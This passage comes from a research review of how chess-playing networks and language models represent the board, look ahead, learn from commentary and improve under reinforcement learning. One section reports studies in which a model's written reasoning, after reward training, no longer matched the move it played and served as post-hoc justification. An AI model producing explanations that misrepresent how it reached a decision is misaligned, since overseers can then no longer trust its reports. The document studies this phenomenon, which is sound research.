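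The vector could also work somewhat like a lower temperature, by concentrating probability on fewer moves. That effect alone should also improve play from the normal starting position, where the gain was small. Karvonen attributes the small gain to the average rating in the training games, 1690, which was already above the network's own level and so left little hidden strength to bring out.

A network that receives the players' ratings as input would allow a cleaner test. If inferred weakness is the main cause of the loss after random moves, a high rating in the header should remove most of that loss without any edit to the activations.

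Some of the weakness after random moves is probably real, because even with the skill vector added, the larger network scored 43.2 per cent from those positions, compared with 72.3 per cent from the normal start. Subtracting the vector is less informative than adding it, since almost any disturbance can make a network play worse. But Karvonen kept more than 98 per cent of moves legal in all these tests, so the network that scored only 11.9 per cent was playing weak moves that were almost always legal.

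### Probes at the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity reached nearly the opposite conclusion about internal boards. They trained linear probes for all 24 of their chess networks and concluded, for four reasons, that in most of the networks the board a probe decodes has no causal role in predicting the next token.

Balogh and Jelasity first compared two gradients, the directions in which the activations would have to change to improve the prediction of the next token and the probe's prediction of the board. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, the average was 0.966 for the network trained by next-token prediction on Lichess games, and between 0.97 and 1.00 for the others. They infer that the two tasks use separate parts of the activations.

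When White played to confuse the probe, the Lichess network made some illegal moves, only 19.3 per cent of which were legal on the board that the probe read. In the other cases, the last layer contained a board accurate enough to rule the move out, but the network played it anyway. This attack succeeded less often than random moves did. Training a network to predict the board along with the next token made the probes almost perfect but seemed to do little to prevent illegal moves.

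The conflict with Karvonen is smaller than it seems, mainly because the two studies probed different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whose output is used directly to predict the next token. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. He also tried deleting pieces at one layer at a time in the smaller network. Without any edit, 41.0 per cent of that network's moves were legal on the altered board.

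| Layer edited | Moves legal on the altered board (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7 |
| Layer 2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 3 | 47.6 |
| Layer 4 | 73.4 |
| Layer 5 | 85.5 |
| Layer 6 | 77.2 |
| Layer 7 | 56.8 |
| Layer 8 | 42.5 |

An edit at the last layer had almost no effect. Earlier layers have largely determined the move by then, and any board information that remains is left over from them. The two studies agree where they overlap.

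Other networks may choose the move at a different depth. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model that had learned a board game by reinforcement learning. The experiment copied activations from one board into the model's processing of another board with a different best move. When the activations were copied at layer 25 of 28, the model gave the first board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Activations so close to the output may already contain the chosen move, so the result is stronger evidence of where the decision appears than of where the board is represented.

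There is another reason the gradients are weak evidence. Suppose a network represents the board correctly and rates five moves as plausible, and the human plays the fifth. The next-token gradient then points towards that move, while the board gradient points towards whichever squares the probe is unsure about. There is no reason to expect the two gradients to align, even if the network used the board to find all five moves.

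The attack on the probe has a similar weakness. For the Lichess network, the probe classified 97.0 per cent of squares correctly. That is nearly two errors per board, about seven times as many as Karvonen's best probe made. This may be partly because Balogh and Jelasity used fixed labels for White and Black, which are harder for a linear probe to recover than "mine" and "yours". White could therefore often cause errors in the probe without causing errors in the network.

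The illegal moves are more of a problem for the idea that the network checks its moves against an internal board. A network with an accurate internal board could still make an illegal move by misapplying a rule, for example by moving a pinned piece. Such rule errors were among the most common in these networks. The network could also make illegal moves because it sometimes follows text patterns instead of using its board.

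The effect of training a network to predict the board is less clear than Balogh and Jelasity suggest. It made almost no difference in familiar positions, but it seemed to help after random openings. Against an opponent that moved at random after 60 random half-moves, the ordinary Lichess network failed in 49.5 per cent of games, and the version also trained to predict the board failed in 34.3 per cent. This compares only one pair of networks, but the improvement appears where a more accurate representation of the board should matter most, in positions for which text patterns are a poor guide.

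Balogh and Jelasity did not edit their networks' activations. Deleting pieces from the middle-layer activations, as Karvonen did, would be the most direct way to settle the remaining disagreement.

### Why squares that do not matter yet are represented

It is puzzling that the network represents the full board, because next-token training rewards it for predicting the next move, and most squares have no bearing on whether that move is legal. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why the network learns these squares anyway, by dividing the training signal for any internal feature into three parts.

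"Direct learning" rewards a feature for helping to predict the next token. "Pre-caching" rewards it for helping to predict later tokens, because the network can reuse activations from earlier in the sequence. "Circuit sharing" occurs because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so a computation that is useful at move 30 also runs at move 10, even if it isn't useful there.

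Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello network, then repeated the training with the same data in the same order. In the repeat, they split each update into its three parts and measured how far each part moved a feature towards its final form. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the total influence on the representation of a square. A positive number means the training signal helped build the representation.

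| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the legal next moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning has no clear effect on squares that are irrelevant to the next move, but the other two parts still favour representing them, so the network does represent these squares, only less well. This explains why an Othello network tends to confuse boards with the same legal moves, as Vafa and colleagues found earlier. The gap between relevant and irrelevant squares also grows in deeper layers. If chess networks behave the same way, this is another reason to expect a poorer representation of the board at the last layer.

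The training loss on any single move rewards tracking only part of the board, but the loss over a whole game rewards tracking nearly all of it, because a pawn that is irrelevant now may block a rook twenty moves later.

### Looking ahead

An accurate representation of the board is enough to choose legal moves, but whether a move is good often depends on how the opponent can reply. A network could choose good moves using rules of thumb about the current position, such as a preference for attacking two pieces at once, or it could represent future moves internally.

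The best evidence for the second possibility comes from the neural network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this network without the engine's usual search. The network has 109 million parameters and processes each of the 64 squares as a separate token, so researchers can see what it stores at each square. The paper used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

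In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information at h4. To test this, they made a slightly altered copy of each position in which the winning move no longer worked as well. They copied the activations at a single square from the altered position into the network's processing of the original. At layer 10, copying the square where the third half-move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest reduction from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination.

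They also found an attention head that often passes information from the destination of the third half-move back to that of the first. Blocking this single connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third half-move with 92 per cent accuracy.

These results apply to selected puzzles that a weaker network failed. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the evidence depended strongly on the type of puzzle. The attention head was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less so otherwise. Cruz also found some information about the fifth and seventh half-moves, though the probe for the seventh was only slightly better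 than one for a random network. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one line.

The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each of Leela's layers into move probabilities. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and in 97.0 per cent of them the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning also favoured the position after the correct move. The solutions were mostly sacrifices, which the later layers replaced with safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to counter this preference for safety,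 the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had missed. Karvonen's skill vector similarly brings out better moves than the network plays by default. A network's output alone is therefore not a reliable measure of its abilities.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a general image-generating model on pictures of chess puzzles to mark the best move in colour. The model found the right move in 56.0 per cent of 10,000 new puzzles, while copying the answer from the most similar training position worked in 18.6 per cent. When a change to one piece made a different move best, the model found the new move 39.5 per cent of the time and copying found it 6.7 per cent of the time. The model clearly responds to the position, but its correct answers do not establish that it represents future moves.

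Razlighi and colleagues also found that a video model chose the first move of a puzzle slightly more accurately when it was trained to draw the whole solution, including the opponent's replies. They trained two versions on the same 400,000 puzzles. The version that learned to draw only the first move chose it correctly 21.4 per cent of the time, while the version that learned to draw the whole solution did so 24.6 per cent of the time.

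These networks learned from board positions rather than move text. Leela is trained to predict which moves the engine's own search examined most, so it learns from the results of looking ahead. The image and video models learned from pictures of boards paired with puzzle solutions. A game transcript also contains the continuation, but in next-token training the network predicts each later move only after seeing the moves before it. It never has to produce the whole line from the current position, as the video model did.

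Much less is known about look-ahead in networks trained on text. Karvonen probed for the current board and the players' skill but not for future moves. Rofin and colleagues found that the activations of Gemma 2, a general language model from Google, contain some information about tokens several places ahead. But the features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less to this information than the features used for the next token. The researchers conclude that the model is not planning, and that what helps to predict one token tends to help with its neighbours too. Their test used ordinary text, where the next few words rarely depend on an opponent's best reply, so it doesn't rule out look-ahead in a chess network.

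Allie's large gain from an added search suggests, indirectly, that any look-ahead the network had learned from transcripts was limited.

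## Training on moves together with commentary

A list of moves leaves out most of what the players considered. Annotators restore some of it by giving lines that nobody played, explaining why they fail, and naming the plan behind a quiet move. A model trained on annotated games might learn to look further ahead than one trained on moves alone, or it might learn to write plausible chess commentary that doesn't affect the moves it picks.

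In PGN, a comment normally comes after the move it explains. In the 1979 game, "White overlooks the threat" appears after 5. g3 and before Black's mating reply. Next-token training on that record teaches a model to write the comment given the move, which is explanation after the fact. It also teaches the model to predict Black's reply given the comment, so a comment can serve as a cue for the next move.

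### ChessGPT

For ChessGPT, Feng and colleagues combined game records and chess writing into a single training corpus of 28.1 million documents, or 42.8 gigabytes of text.

| Kind of text | Contents | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 17.5 million online games, 440,000 professional games, 3 million engine games, 3.2 million puzzles, 1.9 million generated exercises | 26.3 |
| Prose | chess pages from web collections, 73,200 blog articles, about 8,400 books, 140,000 forum posts | 14.0 |
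| Games with commentary | 245,000 annotated games with 1.3 million board-comment pairs, transcripts of 83,000 videos | 1.6 |
| Conversations | 410,000 from Reddit, about 3,900 written by GPT-4 | 0.9 |

A program generated the exercises, such as giving the FEN line for the position reached by a list of moves, or listing every legal move in a position. For the videos, Feng and colleagues used image recognition to read the board position from the screen and paired it with the words spoken at that moment. The annotated games, in which each comment is attached to a particular move, make up only about 1.5 per cent of the collection by size.

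Feng and colleagues produced ChessGPT-Base by taking RedPajama, an open general-purpose language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and continuing its training on everything except the conversations. They then trained ChessGPT-Base on the conversations and on general question-and-answer data to produce ChessGPT-Chat. They also trained a separate network, ChessCLIP, on the annotated games alone. ChessCLIP gives a high similarity score to a board and a comment that belong together. It can choose a move by scoring every legal one against a description, but it doesn't write text.

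The first group of tests checks whether the models can follow the board. On Toshniwal and colleagues' test, ChessGPT-Base named a legal arrival square 98.1 per cent of the time in long real games and 92.8 per cent in long synthetic ones. RedPajama, without the chess training, scored 51.9 and 42.2 per cent. ChessGPT-Base also had to write the whole position as a FEN line. For long games, its lines were on average 95.4 per cent similar to the correct ones when the game was in PGN, and 85.7 per cent when it was in UCI, which leaves out the names of the pieces. Similarity is based on the number of characters that would need changing, so 85.7 per cent means about nine errors in a line of 60 characters.

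These scores are good evidence that the network recovers most of the board from the text. They are weak evidence about what the model learns from commentary, or even from next-token training on games, because the 1.9 million exercises trained it directly on these conversions.

In the second group of tests, a model reads part of a game and has to say whether White is better, Black is better or the position is level, with Stockfish's evaluation as the right answer. ChessGPT-Base scored 43.1 per cent, where guessing would give about 33. When Feng and colleagues added an opening brace, which begins a comment in PGN, to the end of the prompt, the score rose to 53.7 per cent. Comments are where people write about who stands better, so such a judgement is likely to come next after a brace.

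A hint had a much larger effect in the third group, which tests the choice of moves. When the next move could give mate, ChessGPT-Base wrote the mating move 26.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 71.4 per cent when the prompt ended with a comment such as "Now white has checkmate in one move". The comment doesn't identify the move, and the general-purpose models given the same hint found the mate in less than 2 per cent of cases. ChessGPT-Base must therefore use the position to find the mate, although it misses most of these mates without the hint.

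This fits a model that predicts what players of a certain kind would do. In the example Feng and colleagues print, White moves the king out on move 2, and a reader would not expect that player to find a mate sixteen moves later. A comment announcing the mate changes that expectation. The model may also have learned a more local pattern, since in annotated games the move after such a comment is usually the mating move. Either way, the ability depends on a textual cue that a policy would not need, because the board alone determines whether there is a mate.

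Training on conversations seems to have removed the dependence on the hint, since ChessGPT-Chat found the mate about equally often with it (56.8 per cent) and without it (59.4 per cent). The scoring method mattered as much as the hint. When Feng and colleagues posed the task as a multiple-choice question over the legal moves, ChessGPT-Chat scored only 11.3 per cent with the hint.

In the last test, the header lists ratings for both players, and the model has to choose a move at that level. Stockfish ranks the legal moves, and the model's choice scores from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, so random play scores about 50. As White, ChessGPT-Base scored 59.4 when its listed rating was 700 to 1000 and 59.8 when it was 2700 to 3000. It scored 58.9 and 59.6 in the two bands in between, and the margin of error is about one point.

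Feng and colleagues conclude that the model may have learned one average policy and makes little use of the ratings. Allie's play does depend on the rating in its input, so the failure probably comes from ChessGPT's training rather than a limit of the method. But a score of 59 is very low. With 30 legal moves, it corresponds to playing about the thirteenth-best move, which is probably worse than the average player in the data would choose. The prompt may be part of the problem, because in the two examples that Feng and colleagues print, the players' ratings differ by 1,000 and 2,000 points, which is rare in real games.

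The scores for Black, between 51.9 and 53.0, are hard to use because the scale appears to be reversed. In the printed example for Black, a white pawn attacks the queen. Moves that leave the queen there score close to the maximum, while capturing the pawn with a rook scores 0.

ChessGPT-Base did worst at commentary. Feng and colleagues gave it a game in which White's queen has just captured on e6 with check and Black has blocked with a bishop, and asked for a step-by-step analysis. One of its three answers said Black had a weak pawn on e6, the square White's queen occupies. Another recommended chess software, and the third repeated the moves. Asked to convert the same game to FEN, the model continued the game instead. One continuation was 15. Rad1 Qxb2 16. Nf6+ Nxf6 17. Qxe7#, in which every move is legal and the last is checkmate. For this position, at least, the model's moves fitted the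 board far better than its prose did. ChessGPT-Chat wrote more coherent analysis, and one of its answers correctly named the opening as the Philidor Defence.

These results do not show what the commentary contributed, because Feng and colleagues did not train a version on games alone. They compared ChessGPT with models that had no special chess training, so any part of the training collection could account for the gains. ChessCLIP, which learned only from annotated games, comes closest to isolating the effect of commentary. It picked the right comment out of four 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for ChessGPT-Base, but found the mate in one in only 2.9 per cent of cases. It had learned to match text with board positions but not to play, though Feng and colleagues point out that annotators rarely write about a mate in one.

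### Training with and without explanations

Dionisopoulos and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, on different chess texts, using 15 million tokens for each copy. The model receives the position as a diagram made of letters, so it doesn't have to work out the board from a game record. They then trained each copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers on about 8,000 tasks.

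Three of the six training texts contain prose. "Sampled reasoning" was written by a larger language model and kept only when the reasoning led to a good enough answer. "Explained lines" were written by a language model that received a candidate move with Stockfish's best continuation and explained whether the move was a good idea. "Search in words" is a Stockfish search that a program turned into sentences using templates. The three texts without prose are short factual questions about the board, the best move on its own, and the best line of four to six half-moves followed by the resulting change in Stockfish's score.

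The table lists the main component of each training text. Move quality is the average rank of the model's legal moves, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

| Main training text | Prose | Legal moves before rewards (%) | Legal moves after rewards (%) | Move quality after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled reasoning | yes | 37 | 73 | 0.60 |
| Explained lines | yes | 36 | 71 | 0.54 |
| Search in words | yes | 40 | 67 | 0.53 |
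| Board questions | no | 44 | 72 | 0.54 |
| Best line | no | 48 | 85 | 0.63 |
| Best move | no | 44 | 93 | 0.71 |

The copies trained on prose did slightly worse than the best-move copy before the reward stage and clearly worse after it. The copies that did well had practised choosing good moves. Leaving out prose was not enough by itself, since the copies trained on board questions did no better than those trained on explanations.

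A best-move answer takes about four tokens, whereas an explanation can easily take a hundred or more, so the same token budget covers far more positions without explanations. The comparison therefore shows that a model learns less chess per token when the training data includes explanations. It does not show that the model learns less from each position when an explanation is included. Testing that would require training on the same positions with and without explanations.

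Errors in the explanations may also have played a part. In one sample, the language model produced a false warning that Black would lose material. But the search in words contained no such errors and did no better. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that most of its tokens carry no information about chess. They trained a small model on each text and measured the share of tokens that it then predicted with a probability above 0.995. This share was 71 per cent for the search in words, because the model had memorised the templates, and 29 per cent for the best moves. Predictable tokens can't be the whole explanation, since they made up only 21 per cent of the sampled reasoning and 10 per cent of the explained lines. In free prose, much of the remaining unpredictability comes from the wording.

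A small amount of prose may still help. Dionisopoulos and colleagues mixed a little of nearly every text into the best-move data. The model became better at picking the best of five moves (from 37 to 41 per cent) and the worst of five (from 45 to 55 per cent), but its share of legal moves fell from 93 to 90 per cent. Since they added everything at once, the gain could come from the board questions or the best lines rather than the prose.

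### Whether the reasons lead to the move

Reasons that a model writes after its move cannot have influenced the move. If the model writes its reasons first, it computes the move from text that includes them, so they can influence the move, but nothing in the training forces them to.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues' models write their reasoning before giving a move. To measure how well the move follows from the reasoning, the researchers had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rate the match from 1 to 10. Its ratings had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two team members, who each rated fewer than a hundred samples. In the example they print, which received a 1, the reasoning includes a possible king move to f2 and then a plan to make the rooks more active, but the model's answer is b2b3, which appears nowhere in the reasoning.

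That model came from a larger run of 60 million tokens, mostly best moves. Its reasoning became unfaithful during the reward stage, whereas the reasoning of a model trained mainly on best lines stayed largely faithful. A broader rating, the average of scores for faithfulness, effectiveness and efficiency, fell from 5.0 to 2.2 for the best-move model and rose from 4.9 to 5.1 for the best-line model. Yet the unfaithful model played at least as well, so its moves evidently did not depend much on its written reasoning. After the reward stage, 98 per cent of its moves were legal and their quality was 0.82, compared with 93 per cent and 0.75 for the best-line model.

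Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on single best moves makes the model good at choosing moves but leaves its verbal reasoning weak, so its text becomes an attempt to justify a move it has already chosen. They think training on whole lines teaches the model how positions develop, which its reasoning can draw on. They did not test either idea directly. In their smaller runs, the broader rating also fell from 4.2 to 2.4 for the model trained on best lines, so training on several moves at a time does not reliably prevent the decline.

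A judge that compares an explanation with a move can only detect whether they agree. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) applied a stricter test of whether an explanation contains enough about the position to identify the move. GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model, chose and explained moves for 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova deleted explicit mentions of moves from the explanations, then asked a second model, the decoder, to guess each move from the position and the remaining text.

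When GPT-4.1-mini itself was the decoder, its guess matched the original move 38 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the style of explanation, and the correct solution only 6 to 9 per cent of the time. The explanations seem to convey the move that the model chose, even when it was wrong, but GPT-4.1-mini may simply have chosen the same move again from the same position. Parfenova reports no run in which it guessed without the explanation, though she does report such runs for two other decoders on 50 of the puzzles. The table gives the percentage of guesses that matched GPT-4.1-mini's move.

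| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Position and explanation without moves | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0 | 73.7 |

Once the moves are removed, the explanation adds almost nothing, and the small gains are within the margin of error. But the test could have missed a modest signal, because with the position alone, the Llama decoder returned a readable move only half the time and the Qwen decoder even less often. An explanation that gives the real reason for a move may also fail the test, because the same reason can fit several moves. For example, "The king has to become active" could fit three different king moves.

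Parfenova's token-level test measures the probabilities that a model gives to moves. Qwen2.5-32B scored every legal move in 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation by GPT-4.1-mini in the prompt. In the trials with brief explanations, it ranked the correct solution among its top three moves in 42 per cent of puzzles when it saw only the position. With the explanation added but its moves removed, the figure was 36 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. With an explanation of a different puzzle, it was 26 per cent, a reliable drop. The same happened with calculation-style explanations, but not clearly with lesson-style ones.

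So text placed before the move can change a model's choice, even when it is about another position. A comparison with a passage of the same length that was not about chess would have shown whether the chess content caused the drop. The experiment also can't show how GPT-4.1-mini chose its own moves, as Parfenova acknowledges, because a different model did the scoring.

Familiar chess vocabulary was a poor sign of good reasoning. In rook endings, the chosen move was guessed 52 per cent of the time when the explanation used the expected terms and 40 per cent when it did not, but the share of correct moves was 9 per cent with those terms and 14 per cent without them. These results all come from a weak player, GPT-4.1-mini. Only about half of its moves were legal and 8 per cent were correct, so there was often no good reason for the move it chose.

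### Connecting a language model to a chess network

One way to get better explanations is to start from a stronger player. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN by joining a language model with 3 billion parameters to a version of the Leela network, which runs without search, as in Jenner and colleagues' tests. They inserted 16 new blocks between the language model's layers to give it access to Leela's activations as it generates text. Each block has a gate that starts at zero, so the language model at first works exactly as before, and training gradually opens the gates.

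In the first stage of training, the new blocks learned to answer questions about the board while Leela and the language model stayed fixed. The questions first covered where the pieces stand, then what they can capture, and then both of these after up to eight further moves. On new questions, accuracy for piece placement was above 99.9 per cent in both current and future positions. Accuracy for legal moves, captures and checks was 99.0 per cent in current positions and 96.1 per cent in future ones. The model then learned the format of an explanation from about 8,600 examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose model. Each explanation contains prose, a best move, the line expected to follow it, three promising moves and an evaluation.

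The main stage imitates a step of chess search. If V(s) is the value of position s for the player to move, a search computes

V(s) = maxₐ [−V(sₐ)],

where sₐ is the position after move a, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Bhaskar and colleagues carry out a similar step with written explanations:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position after each of those moves.
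3. If one of these explanations goes badly wrong, the procedure moves to that position and starts again there.
4. Another language model merges the three explanations into one for the starting position, with instructions to add nothing new.
5. The merged explanation becomes training data only if its main line is better than the model's original line at the first move where they differ.

After each round of training, the resulting model wrote the explanations used in the next. Over seven rounds, the rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697, which was higher than the general-purpose models in the same test. Each rating is based on 32 games against engines, which by the Elo formula gives a margin of error of roughly 150 points either way. The change from any one round to the next is therefore uncertain, but the total gain of 915 points is too large for this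 margin to explain.

QUEEN achieved this gain partly by relying on Stockfish, whose analysis determines which moves count as mistakes and which lines are better. Stockfish also supplies a good move when all three of the model's suggestions are bad, and its numerical evaluation replaces the one in each merged explanation.

Bhaskar and colleagues separately removed Leela and the questions about the board, training each version as far as the stage that used examples from GPT-5.6-Sol. At that point the complete model had a rating of 1782, and its first move avoided serious mistakes in 73.9 per cent of tactical puzzles. That share was 9.7 per cent when a list of pieces replaced Leela, and 1.3 per cent when the model kept Leela but was not trained on the questions. Both reduced models were rated 514, the rating given to a model that loses all 32 games. So the chess knowledge in QUEEN's early play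 came mainly from Leela, and the language model had to be trained to use it.

In another variant, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the examples from GPT-5.6-Sol with explanations that a program assembled from templates and an engine search. This version was stronger in each of the first four ratings, starting at 2115 instead of 1782 and reaching 2497 instead of 2346. More natural prose did not produce better play, and the improvement probably came from the searched lines inside the explanations. None of these variants kept the searched moves without the prose, so QUEEN does not show whether writing explanations makes a model stronger.

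QUEEN could still be reading Leela's preferred move and writing an analysis to fit it. To check, Bhaskar and colleagues selected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best. QUEEN chose Leela's first choice in 46.2 per cent of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1 per cent, and a move outside the top five in 14.7 per cent. This rules out exact copying, but when five moves are almost equal, a slightly inaccurate copy would often pick a different one, so the result doesn't show how much the written analysis contributes. A better test would be to keep Leela's activations fixed, alter the analysis, and see whether the final move changes.

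QUEEN's choice of move is more reliable than the reasons it writes. In tactical puzzles, its first move avoided serious mistakes 91.6 per cent of the time, but the whole line it gave in support did so only 68.8 per cent of the time. In about 23 per cent of puzzles, therefore, QUEEN recommended a sound move but justified it with a line in which one side makes a serious mistake. In ordinary positions the figure was about 30 per cent. One would expect this gap if much of the choice of move comes directly from Leela. A language model that judged the prose gave QUEEN only 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, and Bhaskar and colleagues say that false descriptions can survive the merging step and pass into the next round.

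Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, examined whether words could replace this kind of direct connection. Their language model, LLAMIA, can query a Leela network about the current position or one it reaches by trying out moves. Each query returns text listing Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values, along with 32 vectors that a small network computes from Leela's activations and inserts among the language model's tokens. A control model, LLAMIA-Verb, had the same training but received only the text.

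Harini and colleagues found that LLAMIA earned higher rewards than LLAMIA-Verb on all six tasks they tested, which included predicting human moves, judging how difficult or interesting a puzzle is, and writing commentary. The lead widened during training and persisted as the language model grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters. LLAMIA-Verb hardly improved on commentary or on judging how interesting a puzzle is. It ended up following the engine's suggestion on every task, while LLAMIA learned to query positions several moves ahead.

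The comparison tested only one short summary, and a fuller description in words might have narrowed the gap. Human comments usually contain even less detail, often mentioning one threat or plan in a position with thirty pieces. A model that learns to predict them must therefore get most of its information about the position from the moves.

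## What reinforcement learning adds afterwards

After a model has learned from human game records what people played, reinforcement learning adds information about which moves work. The model tries moves, a program scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. How much this helps should depend on what the model learned from the transcripts, because reward can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally.

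Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight, and each attempt with reward r gets the weight

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successes get a weight of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, there are no differences in reward to learn from. A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts has at least one success in 34 per cent of its groups of eight, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has at least one success in less than 1 per cent of them.

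A network with a usable policy should therefore start improving early, and a better policy should lead to faster improvement. A network that has learned only text patterns should rarely receive a reward, except where those patterns happen to lead to the right move.

### From human games to rewarded puzzles

Shen and colleagues tested this on networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 200 million to 52 billion tokens of Lichess games. They removed every game that passed through a position they planned to use in a later stage.

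In the second stage, the networks learned to reason by writing sequences of moves, without any words. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained network proposed eight first moves and played out several continuations of each. The networks being trained learned to write these lines one after another and then choose the one that Stockfish rated best.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 62,000 other puzzles, most of them easy. A network received a reward of 1 if all its moves matched the solution, and 0 otherwise.

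Shen and colleagues measure success in two ways. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled attempt is right, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen is. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

so a puzzle with p = 0.05 has a pass@16 of 56 per cent. The two measures can diverge when averaged over many puzzles. A model that always solves half the puzzles and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent on both. A model that solves every puzzle half the time also has a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but its pass@16 is almost 100.

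### What the loss on human games predicts

Networks that predicted human games better were also better at puzzles, even before the second stage. Shen and colleagues varied the balance between model size and training tokens for a fixed amount of computation. The balance that gave the lowest loss on unseen human games was close to the one that gave the highest pass@1 and pass@16.

They then ran reinforcement learning from 36 starting points, with networks of 20 to 680 million parameters, and fitted a line to each run:

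R = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C / C₀).

Here R is pass@1 on puzzles rated 1600 to 2400, C is the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the fitted success rate at a reference amount C₀. B is the gain in R from a tenfold increase in C.

Networks with a lower loss on human games almost always had a higher R₀. The rank correlation between loss and R₀ was −0.93 at a small reference amount and −0.99 at a large one. The loss explained 98 per cent of the variation in success at the large amount, but only 70 per cent before reinforcement learning began.

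The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, B, grew with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. The effect was modest: ten times as many tokens raised B by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for a weaker pretrained network. For the 20-million-parameter network, the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew.

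These results fit the prediction that a better policy improves faster, and they are stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models because the researchers controlled how many games each network saw. But they do not show whether the faster improvement came from better board tracking or better knowledge of text patterns, since more training on games should improve both. The second stage also trained every network on answers chosen by Stockfish, so the reward stage did not start from a pure imitation of human games.

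Pass@16 changed much less than pass@1. It rose quickly at first in the smallest of these networks, but stayed nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. For the larger networks, extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation.

### How reward changes the choice of moves

Pass@16 may have stayed flat because reinforcement learning works like a lower sampling temperature, making likely moves more likely in every position. If so, raising the network's earlier move probabilities to some power α and rescaling them should reproduce its later policy. Shen and colleagues tested this on a network with 50 million parameters, estimating its move probabilities in each position by averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces.

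The single α that best fit all positions rose from 1.05 after 50 updates to 1.35 after 750, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.74. The network became more decisive, with the entropy of its move probabilities falling from 1.370 to 0.705, roughly the change from an even choice among four moves to an even choice between two. But a single α accounted for only 17 per cent of the difference between the two policies. Even with a separate α for each position, the fit was almost perfect in some positions and nearly useless in others.

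The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the correct move in each test position. On easy puzzles, it was usually among the network's top three moves already and became more probable. On harder puzzles, it more often either rose into the top three from a probability below 5 per cent or stayed outside the top three while the most probable wrong move gained probability. These opposite effects help explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 does not.

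In one very hard puzzle, the correct move was b6e3. After pretraining, the network gave about 95 per cent of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to b6e3. The second stage spread the probability over many moves but left b6e3 with little. During reinforcement learning, b6e3 became the most probable move, although another wrong move, b6b4, kept a large share of the probability.

The test puzzles share no positions with the training puzzles, so the network never practised on this position. Rewards on other puzzles must have changed how it chooses moves here, and memorised answers cannot explain that change.

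The moves in the reasoning traces also improved for both sides, and the traces covered more alternatives, but they did not extend further ahead. Even late in training, few contained the first four steps of a longer solution.

### Starting with little chess skill

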